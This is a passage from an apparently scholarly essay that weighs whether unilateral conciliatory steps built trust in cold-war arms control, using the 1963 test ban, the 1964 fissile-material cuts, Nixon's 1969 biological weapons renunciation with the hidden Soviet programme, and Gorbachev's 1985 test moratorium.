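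Even small amounts of real money seem to affect cooperation. In recent experiments, pairs of Canadian undergraduates cooperated more when they played the prisoner's dilemma for cash with visible choices than when they played for no money with hidden choices. This fits the idea that people learn to trust by taking a risk and seeing that the other person doesn't take advantage of it. But the stakes were small, so the experiments are weak evidence about what happens when the risk is enormous.

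The more serious problem is that the experiments removed uncertainties and pressures that governments face. The Purdue students knew the exact payoffs, the two types their partner could be and the odds of each, and they could see every move. A government has to guess all of this, and may be wrong about its own payoffs too. The scripted opponents in Lindskold's studies did not have to win elections or satisfy arms manufacturers. It therefore seems reasonable to apply the direction of the results to governments, such as the advantage of announcing a step and the weakness of steps that give up very little, but not the percentages.

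As Patell and Guest point out, the standard models of costly signals treat a party's type as fixed, whereas governments change hands and leaders change their minds. A costly concession can accurately show one president's intentions and still reveal very little about the next president's.

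## Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963–1964

Osgood's supporters often cite the summer of 1963 as evidence that his approach works. On 10 June President Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Eight weeks later the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning such tests. But the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing before, after a Soviet initiative in 1958, and that halt had collapsed.

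### The first halt, 1958–1961

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm about fallout grew after 1954, when a huge American explosion in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its tests.

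Moscow gave up little by doing this, because it had just finished one series of tests and the United States was about to begin another. State Department analysts also suspected that Soviet leaders saw a test ban as an easy way to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Still, the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. President Eisenhower had complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he did not want to reinforce that impression.

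Eisenhower first agreed with the British and Soviet leaders to hold a conference of scientists in Geneva. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three hurried through some last tests in September and October and then stopped. Eisenhower's offer came just under five months after the Soviet initiative, which probably helped to prompt it. But the halt also suited Washington, since a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had reported that the United States would be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year.

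The three governments then tried to turn the halt into a treaty but got stuck on inspections. In January 1959 American scientists announced that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva conference had concluded. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion, and the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected Moscow to see it as a breach of faith. The new figures were wrong because an Air Force office had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Although nobody had cheated, the episode gave each side more reason to suspect the other.

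The negotiators came close to a deal in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the chance disappeared. The American pledge not to test had already run out at the end of 1959, after which Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume but would give notice. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again. Kennedy replied with underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

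An informal halt had therefore proved easy both to start and to end, so Kennedy had good reason to doubt the value of another.

### Before the speech

The dispute over inspections also produced a concession that failed. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Washington thought seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of underground events. It wanted a limited number of inspections each year to deter cheating. Moscow claimed that each country's own instruments were enough.

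At the end of 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev conceded the principle of inspections and offered two or three a year. He hated the idea of foreign inspectors and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The offer was arguably more painful for him than anything Kennedy gave up the following June. He said he made it because an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would accept two to four. Dean denied this, and his interpreter supported him. The Americans welcomed the principle but asked for eight to ten inspections. Kennedy was privately willing to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single one.

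Khrushchev had made his offer conditional on a bargain, so it was not a unilateral initiative in Osgood's sense. But it shows how a concession can do harm when the two sides disagree about what was promised in return.

Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept exchanging private letters. The State Department's *April 1963*, a list of documents from that month, includes Macmillan's suggested changes to letters he and Kennedy were preparing for Khrushchev. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, also met Khrushchev several times to help the two governments get past the quarrel over numbers. Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington included some of Cousins's language.

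In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and the cold war. He recalled that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and he warned against "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". He announced that he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

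The halt itself gave up very little. The United States had last tested in the atmosphere in November 1962 and the Soviet Union in December, and Kennedy's promise did not cover underground tests. Its great advantage over most concessions was that the Soviet Union could check it without sending inspectors or trusting the Americans, because atmospheric explosions scatter debris that instruments can detect from far away.

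Kennedy followed some of Osgood's rules. He announced the testing halt publicly, explained its purpose and kept the deterrent. But he did not promise to continue the halt if the other side tested, and he did not present it as the start of a series.

### The exchange of steps

| Step | Who moved first | What it cost | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to atmospheric tests, 10 June 1963 | United States | Little, as neither superpower had tested there for months | Unilateral, but conditional on restraint by others |
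| Publication of the speech and easing of radio jamming, June 1963 | Soviet Union | Some control over what Soviet citizens read and heard | Unilateral response |
| Hotline agreement, 20 June 1963 | United States, in 1962 | Almost nothing | Negotiated |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | United States and Britain, with earlier offers | Atmospheric testing, and a political fight in Washington | Negotiated |
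| Wheat sale, approved 9 October 1963 | Soviet Union, as a buyer | Gold for Moscow, domestic criticism for Kennedy | Commercial deal |
| UN resolution on weapons in orbit, 17 October 1963 | United States, with a statement in 1962 | Little, as neither side had such weapons in orbit | Reciprocal declarations, then a non-binding resolution |
| Cuts in fissile material production, January to April 1964 | United States | Little for Washington, uncertain for Moscow | Reciprocal, after private messages |

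The fastest Soviet responses also had the fewest other explanations. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full within days. Kennedy had said in it that the United States did not need to jam foreign broadcasts, and later in June the Soviet Union stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's radio station. These steps were completely different in kind from a halt to nuclear tests, as Osgood had said a response might be. They also carried some risk for a government that relied on censorship.

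Other items fit the story less well. The Clinton St. Quarterly reports that five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. But in January 1960 he had already told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the country was cutting bomber production because missiles were making bombers obsolete. A rival should discount an announcement that an obsolete programme is ending.

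The same article counts the hotline, a direct teletype link between the two capitals, as an agreement reached within ten days of the speech. The timing is correct, but the United States had proposed the link in December 1962, the Soviet Union had accepted the idea in April 1963, and Kennedy mentioned the proposed link in his speech. The two governments would probably have signed the agreement that summer anyway.

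The wheat sale resulted more from bad weather than from diplomacy. After a poor harvest, the Soviet Union bought grain from Canada and then looked to the United States, where farmers had a surplus to sell. In October, Kennedy approved private sales worth around $250 million. This still took some political courage, because opponents accused him of feeding an enemy.

The United States and the Soviet Union reciprocated more evenly over weapons in space. A senior Pentagon official said in September 1962 that the United States had no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that his government was ready for an agreement. Kennedy accepted the next day, with each government giving up an option it was not using. The General Assembly then called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit.

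### What the treaty banned and what it left free

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was the most important result. The Americans had offered versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, all places where countries could monitor one another without inspectors. Until the late spring of 1963, Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban out of hand and insisted on a ban on all tests. On 2 July in East Berlin, 22 days after Kennedy's speech, he called for a partial ban himself.

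When the talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew all his earlier offers on inspections. The Western negotiators suggested safeguards against spying, which he compared to a cat promising not to eat mice. With inspections no longer under discussion, the three governments agreed on a text within ten days.

The treaty allowed underground tests, which was essential to its success in Washington. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that the country needed energetic testing in all environments. In August they accepted the treaty on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion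 and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine, which made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit the arms race but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty's clearest benefit was to public health, because the two largest testing programmes stopped putting fallout into the air.

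The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes underground tests that leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders after 1963. State Department officials noted Soviet "technical violations", but under an informal understanding, neither government criticised the other in public. This looks like the generosity that Axelrod and Wu recommended for noisy games. It worked here partly because each side knew that its own tests sometimes leaked too.

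France and China refused to sign. Kennedy hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle would not accept conditions on how France could use its weapons. France later held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. Both governments regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. Their view is understandable, since the treaty would have made latecomers give up the cheapest way of testing after the superpowers had used it hundreds of times.

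The treaty survived without France and China because it did not strictly require every nuclear power to join. Each test that the superpowers moved underground reduced fallout, whatever the other two countries did. The treaty failed to achieve Kennedy's other aim, keeping China from getting the bomb, which depended on China itself. American officials had foreseen this danger and insisted on a clause that let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

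### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment"

The usual interpretation of these months comes from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's article "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). Etzioni treated them as close to a test of the theory that unilateral gestures, even mostly symbolic ones, can reduce tension enough for rivals to negotiate. The Soviet Union had answered American steps with its own, and the critics' warnings had not come true. But the exchange stopped before either side had risked much, so it could not show what would have happened at higher stakes.

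The evidence is mixed on whether Kennedy was deliberately testing Osgood's ideas. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's presidential papers, in one case as a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. These listings are better evidence that the book reached Kennedy than that he read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

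A strategy can work even if the person using it doesn't know its name, but Etzioni's account of the autumn shows another reason the lack of a plan mattered. The Russians also began "offering some initiatives of their own", as the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes Etzioni, although critics had worried that they would take the American concessions and give nothing back. Washington then had to reciprocate or let the new mood fade, and it had no next step ready.

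Etzioni argued that the Kennedy administration let the process stall because officials thought public hopes in the West were getting out of hand, allies objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The declassified record supports him about the allies. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was angry that Washington had not consulted him about the treaty, and he feared that it would imply recognition of East Germany. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, which the State Department wanted to avoid because it might mean accepting the division of Germany.

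Besides mistrusting Khrushchev, the American government did not want the pact he was offering, and no amount of reassurance would have changed that. Osgood's scheme has a gap here, because it depends on a series of acceptable next steps, which may not exist. In 1963 the superpowers soon used up the steps that were easy for both of them, and the next ones would have strained the United States' relations with its allies.

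Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November. Bunn argues that Etzioni's story ends too early, since steps of the same kind continued under Lyndon Johnson.

### What caused the thaw?

Some historians give the most weight to the Cuban missile crisis. *1963*, a dissertation from George Washington University, describes Kennedy as changing course after October 1962 because he was determined to avoid another such moment. Burr and Montford also think the crisis made both sides more interested in a test ban. But the talks failed in January 1963, and Khrushchev hardened his position in March. The crisis therefore better explains why both men wanted an agreement than why they reached one in July.

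The Soviet dispute with China is a stronger alternative explanation. The two countries had been quarrelling for years, and on 14 June 1963, four days after Kennedy's speech, the Chinese party sent Moscow a long letter attacking its whole political line. Chinese and Soviet delegations argued in Moscow in July while the test ban talks were taking place there. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. At a reception, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help to call Beijing to account when China tested its first bomb.

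Within a week, Khrushchev received a friendly speech from one rival and a hostile letter from another, and he then changed his mind about the partial ban. Nobody can tell from the dates how much each influenced him. The two may also have reinforced each other, because a leader who is breaking with one great power has more reason to improve relations with another. The treaty might even have reassured Washington because signing it deepened Khrushchev's split with his largest ally, a far greater loss than giving up the tests.

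Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente*, criticise the older explanation that the nuclear stalemate made both superpowers cautious. They point out that leaders at the time did not take a stalemate for granted. Khrushchev feared that the balance favoured the United States and that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. A treaty that discouraged new nuclear powers helped with his fear about West Germany, regardless of what Kennedy said in his commencement speech.

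The private diplomacy undermines the simplest version of the GRIT story. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks when Kennedy announced them, so the speech cannot have caused them. Someone who read only the newspapers would see an American gesture followed by Soviet cooperation and miss the months of letters before it. But the letters had not settled what the two sides would agree on. In late June, American officials were still preparing to argue about inspections, and at a planning meeting on 20 June the British ambassador in Washington doubted that Moscow would give up its demand for a complete ban.

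There is some direct evidence that the speech helped. Khrushchev called it the best by any American president since Roosevelt. The day after the speech, the CIA reported that a Soviet official at an international organisation thought it had improved the prospects for a test ban. He wrongly expected the inspection problem to be easy and the talks with China to go well, but his view is reasonable evidence of how Soviet officials first reacted.

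In Kydd's model, a concession that an exploitative rival would happily make should not change anyone's mind, and the test halt was such a concession. The speech perhaps carried more political risk than the halt, because Kennedy praised the Russian people and questioned American attitudes 17 months before an election. Even so, the best explanation may be that neither government needed much persuading. Both already wanted some agreement, inspections were blocking the one they were discussing, and a public promise about atmospheric tests drew attention to an agreement that needed no inspections. In that case, Kennedy's step mostly helped the two sides coordinate and gave Khrushchev political cover for a deal he had other reasons to want.

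Two historical studies give more weight to politics inside the United States. *An Uneasy Truce* (See, 2002) gives Kennedy a central role, but attributes the thaw to a combination of developments at every level and emphasises domestic politics. *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis, argues that Kennedy's campaign to get the treaty through the Senate made peaceful coexistence popular, and that he then used this mood to seek a wider settlement. On this view, some of the goodwill resulted from the treaty rather than causing it.

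### "Mutual example" in 1964

The cuts in the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons) are better evidence of reciprocity because the messages between the leaders survive. In January 1964, Johnson announced that the United States was reducing its production of enriched uranium and closing four plutonium reactors. He then offered to shut more plants if the Soviet Union did the same, plant by plant, with inspection on both sides.

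The United States gave up little by doing this. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) cites a 1961 Joint Chiefs estimate that a freeze in mid-1963 would leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union. Johnson later called the material "unneeded". The Soviet Union was behind, so it had reason to continue producing. When the Americans proposed that both sides stop production altogether, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin asked why Moscow should accept, given that the United States had been producing for five years longer.

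In February Johnson suggested privately that inspectors might visit some of the closed plants. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records that Khrushchev ignored the idea in his reply, and that his ambassador mentioned the traditional Soviet policy of "no inspection without actual disarmament". On 9 March Johnson proposed a joint announcement. Khrushchev took so long to respond that American officials worried, but he agreed in April.

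On 20 April, Johnson and Khrushchev made simultaneous statements. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Johnson's new cuts brought the total reduction in production to 20% for plutonium and 40% for enriched uranium, to be completed over four years. Khrushchev stopped construction of two large plutonium reactors and promised to make less enriched uranium, without saying how much less. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could check whether he kept his promise. Britain made a similar announcement.

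The American step clearly influenced the Soviet one here. In his *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev said that he would make his declaration on 20 April because Johnson had chosen that day. But the two steps had taken about two months of private messages to arrange. Khrushchev described the cuts modestly, as steps taken by "mutual example", and added, "This is not a disarmament measure." Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, was more hopeful and listed the cuts with the test ban, the hotline and the UN resolution as first steps towards disarmament.

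Khrushchev wanted to extend the method. He noted that both governments had reduced their military budgets this way, and suggested doing the same with their troops in Germany. If Johnson withdrew some of the American forces permanently stationed in West Germany, Khrushchev would withdraw some of his from East Germany, provided that the West German army did not grow to fill the gap. This was a much larger step than closing surplus reactors, and it depended on the West German government, which was already unhappy about the test ban. In October 1964, less than a year after Kennedy's death, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power.

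## The biological weapons renunciation of 1969 and the nuclear test moratorium of 1985

When Khrushchev promised in 1964 to cut production of enriched uranium, nobody abroad could check that he did. The same problem arose on a larger scale after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union agreed to do the same and signed a treaty, but secretly built a bigger programme than before. In 1985 the Soviet Union made the first move when Mikhail Gorbachev halted its nuclear tests for 19 months, but the United States openly kept testing.

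### What Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limit itself to defensive work such as vaccines. He asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks. None of this depended on what the Soviet Union did, though Nixon supported a British draft treaty against such weapons and said he hoped other nations would follow.

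The United States gave up little of military value by renouncing biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, describe a review that Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had ordered in May. The president's scientific advisers reported that biological weapons acted slowly, deteriorated in storage and behaved unpredictably in the field. A week before the announcement, the National Security Council judged that their value for retaliation was "not great". The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first.

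Nixon also stood to gain politically from the renunciation. Five thousand people had signed a scientists' petition against American policy, open-air tests of the nerve agent VX had caused a public row, and other governments were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. By renouncing biological weapons, he could answer some of his critics without giving up the chemicals his forces were using. He wanted a reputation as a peacemaker, but he was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed and left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

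However, the army had satisfied itself in secret trials on land and at sea that it could mount a large-scale biological attack. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon was deliberately misleading about the weapons' value. American planners feared that poorer countries would build germ weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, so it suited them to have everyone believe they were useless.

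If so, the step worked poorly as a costly signal. Soviet officers who believed that germ weapons had no military use would conclude that Nixon had given up nothing, while those who knew that the weapons worked might doubt that the Americans would really scrap them.

### From renunciation to convention

Washington does not seem to have discussed the renunciation with Moscow beforehand, but it made some effort afterwards to prove that it was carrying it out. In July 1971 it began destroying stocks and converting laboratories to other uses, while American and foreign reporters watched. It published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, to see a converted site. No treaty yet required any of this when the destruction began, so it was an early case of demonstrative verification.

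Petrovsky came with three other officials in August 1972. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a reporter from *Science* who followed the visit. The army had left, but the National Cancer Institute had hardly begun converting the building, and Petrovsky complained that his tour was superficial. He had a point, because a visitor can confirm that one building no longer makes anthrax but can't rule out production elsewhere.

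Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, which the United States would not accept because it wanted to keep its chemical arsenal. In August 1970, about nine months after Nixon's announcement, American negotiators reported signs that Moscow might agree to a separate treaty on biological weapons. By the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft of one. On 5 August the two governments put forward identical texts, and in April 1972 they signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. It bans countries from developing, producing or keeping such weapons but has no system of inspections.

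Nixon's step probably helped persuade Moscow to accept a separate ban on biological weapons. Once the United States had scrapped its own biological weapons, it lost nothing by banning everyone else's, and because it had kept its chemical weapons, it had a firm reason to insist on treating the two separately. But Moscow had other reasons to agree. It was quarrelling with China, it was feeling the expense of the arms race, and it wanted the talks on nuclear missiles to succeed. Both superpowers considered those talks far more important, and they rushed and weakened the British draft of the ban to get to them.

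The Biological Weapons Convention was binding, covered a whole class of weapon, and followed the American renunciation within two and a half years. In 1972 it would have looked like the best result so far for Osgood's idea.

### The programme Moscow hid

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s its programme had stalled. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics, which left Soviet biology far behind. Many defence officials thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, recalled that the military command had considered closing it.

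Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened the officials in Moscow who wanted to close the Soviet biological weapons program, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. If so, the effect lasted only a short time.

The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov helped to defeat them. Ovchinnikov, who was brilliant and well connected, wanted money to bring the new techniques of genetic engineering to the Soviet Union. In 1970 or early 1971 he apparently sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum urging it to use them for weapons. (The evidence comes from a defector who had heard about the memorandum but never read it.) People attribute to him, perhaps wrongly, a remark that explains the tactic: nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov, his ally in the military, ran the existing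 programme and did not want to lose it. He probably argued that the Americans had lied and had moved their work to universities and private companies.

The leadership took their side sometime between 1969 and 1971. A secret decree of 1971 set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but answered to the military. Over the next two decades its scientists worked on projects including antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria and developed a way to mass-produce the Marburg virus. The Soviet biological weapons programme became by far the largest in the world. The Soviet Union had therefore decided to break the convention before signing it, although so few officials had clearance that some of the diplomats who negotiated it may not have known.

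### Did Moscow believe the Americans?

Former Biopreparat scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism, but others, especially in the armed forces, may have believed it. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have accepted American assurances no matter what the Americans did to prove them.

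Even open American publications could add to Soviet suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only people who lacked certain natural defences. American readers could take it as one doctor's speculation, but in the Soviet Union such an article in a military journal would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea.

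The American government also undermined its own message. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, a covert American campaign in the late 1960s fed Moscow false hints of a secret biological programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans, passed on false information that such a programme had survived Nixon's renunciation. The Soviet general staff therefore had a report from one of its own generals that contradicted Nixon's public promise, and at least some of its members probably believed the report.

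Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this campaign "a horrendous mistake". It also shows why Osgood's rule that an initiator must be sincere has to cover the whole government. A president can be sincere about a concession while another part of his government works to make the rival disbelieve it.

Disbelief may not have been the main cause, though. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, because they saw the raw reports and the Americans were destroying their stocks in front of journalists. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win funding for new weapons. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly reasoned as an exploitative type would, telling colleagues who disliked the thaw with Washington that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue their massive military programmes.

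Some Soviet motives had nothing to do with the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists believed that China was the intended target, since its army could draw on a huge population. Nixon could not have calmed that fear by destroying American anthrax, and doing so did not affect Ovchinnikov's wish for modern laboratories.

The archives remain closed, and none of the scientists had the clearance to know why the leadership made its decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine the motive. The most likely explanation seems to be that people in Moscow believed different things, and that those who knew the Americans had stopped had no interest in telling the rest. Kydd's model does not cover this situation, because it assumes a single player who sees a concession and revises one belief. In Moscow, the officials who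 received the evidence about American intentions also stood to gain or lose from what it showed.

Western governments had poor intelligence on the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep covering up the programme while the British and Americans protested. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to denying it.

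### Gorbachev stops testing

Gorbachev took office in March 1985, the month American and Soviet negotiators resumed talks on nuclear weapons. In June he wrote to President Reagan proposing that both countries stop nuclear tests. On 28 July he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He later said he had wanted to break a "vicious circle" and get arms control out of a dead end.

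The United States did not join the moratorium, but Gorbachev kept extending it. He did so in January 1986, when he also proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and again in May, in a speech about the Chernobyl disaster. In August he announced another extension, the fourth by Time magazine's count. He renewed the moratorium once more in January 1987 and ended it after an American test in February. By then the United States had carried out more than 20 tests since the moratorium began.

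At first the moratorium did the Soviet Union little harm, because its latest round of missile modernisation was nearly over and it began only one new strategic missile programme in the 1980s. But Soviet weapons designers lost more with every extension, while their American rivals went on learning from tests. In Patell and Guest's terms, this was an installment cost, which makes a step more convincing the longer it goes on. A Soviet leader who only wanted good publicity would have had good reason to stop after the first refusal.

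Gorbachev persisted, as Osgood had recommended, but without the variety Osgood also called for. He mostly repeated the same step and accompanied it with proposals that would take effect only if others agreed.

### Why Washington kept testing

Many American officials remembered that the Soviet Union had suddenly ended the previous halt in 1961. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, later wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again". They also thought that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the moratorium. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Russians had finished their tests and were asking the Americans to stop before the United States could catch up. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the same complaint. The suspicion was reasonable, since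 the Soviet Union had also tested heavily just before announcing a halt in March 1958. But it better explains why Washington ignored the first five months of the moratorium than why it ignored the next fourteen.

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made matters worse. His private letter arrived on 28 July, and the Soviet news agency, TASS, published the decision the next day. Some American officials dismissed it as a "grandstand call", and Matlock thought Moscow made offers this way when it expected no agreement. Washington was also seeking publicity. In the few hours before TASS published the decision, the White House hurried out its own invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. TASS then called the invitation a distraction.

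Osgood's rule that initiators should announce their steps in public has a drawback, because a rival who comes under public pressure may decide that the pressure is the whole purpose. When Gorbachev extended the test moratorium in August 1986, FBIS (1986), the US government's service for monitoring foreign media, judged that his speech was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. FBIS was probably right about the audience, but that does not show that Gorbachev was insincere about halting tests.

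The official American objection was verification. The United States wanted better ways to check compliance with two treaties it had signed in the 1970s but not ratified, which limited the size of underground explosions. In a December 1985 statement, the White House said Soviet experts could bring any instruments they liked to Nevada (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan thought the two sides should learn to measure explosions before discussing further limits.

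Gorbachev tested this objection on 5 December 1985, when he wrote to Reagan offering to let inspectors visit Soviet test sites if the United States joined the moratorium. Soviet leaders had resisted such inspections for decades. The White House welcomed the inspections but rejected the condition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. Its spokesman said the United States would continue testing to make sure its weapons were reliable and safe.

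Verification was therefore a concern but not the decisive one. In a directive that December, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes a State Department spokesman saying in August 1986 that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". When Reagan and Gorbachev discussed testing in person, the American side would accept ending it only as an ultimate objective, alongside the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

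The United States was modernising its bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and had new weapons to protect from limits on testing. Some officials also thought Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. They were at least partly right, since a Soviet paper written for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 noted that limits on testing would hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

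The Reagan administration preferred that both sides test rather than that neither did. As in the 1955 disarmament talks, reassurance alone could not remove the obstacle. The moratorium could work only by changing American preferences or by shifting the decision to other Americans.

### Did the moratorium pay off later?

Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject of testing limits. Experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and full negotiations followed. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site. Later that year they held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one of the other's explosions. The two treaties from the 1970s entered into force in December 1990, more than five years after Gorbachev's announcement.

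The moratorium probably does not deserve all the credit for this. In September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, Reagan had suggested exchanging visits to test sites, and he repeated the idea throughout the moratorium. In March 1986 he invited Soviet experts to examine CORRTEX, a new American measuring system. Two weeks later the White House repeated the offer while still refusing to stop testing (Reagan Library, 1986). The 1988 experiment was close to what Reagan had asked for all along, so the Soviet Union arguably ended up accepting the American proposal after the United States had waited out the moratorium.

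Gorbachev's offer of inspections did produce a fairly prompt change. Time reported that it led Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to talk about a test ban. Reagan sent a conciliatory letter suggesting that experts from the two sides meet, and after several more months of argument they did. The halt in testing may have made the offer more believable, but the offer was the new element. An exploitative Soviet government would have been especially reluctant to give up secrecy about its military sites, so by Kydd's reasoning the offer should have persuaded the Americans more than the pause in testing.

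The results were also modest. The treaties capped the size of underground tests without limiting their number, and the Joint Verification Experiment did not lead either country to stop testing.

Scholars have also claimed that the moratorium changed how people in the West saw the Soviet Union. The political scientist Alan Collins, in a 1998 article that Bidgood and Revill quote, argued that Moscow's persistence despite American resistance began to break down Western suspicion. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration. Of these groups, only the officials could reciprocate, and apparently few of them changed their view.

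Public opinion still mattered. The Heritage Foundation complained that Gorbachev's announcement had encouraged campaigners for a test-ban resolution in Congress. Horowitz had warned that domestic interests could block a response to an initiative, but in a democracy some of them may also press for one, as these campaigners did without success under Reagan.

Collins (1999), in *Reply*, is less positive about the administration itself. He thinks it was "intent on pocketing the concessions" and believed its own toughness had produced them. This is a serious danger for any initiator. Osgood expected a rival to question whether a concession was sincere, but a rival can accept that it is sincere and attribute it to weakness, in which case it makes sense for the rival to keep up the pressure. Collins notes that suspicion of Gorbachev lasted longer in the United States than in Western Europe, and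 that even in early 1989 the new Bush administration wanted to respond cautiously.

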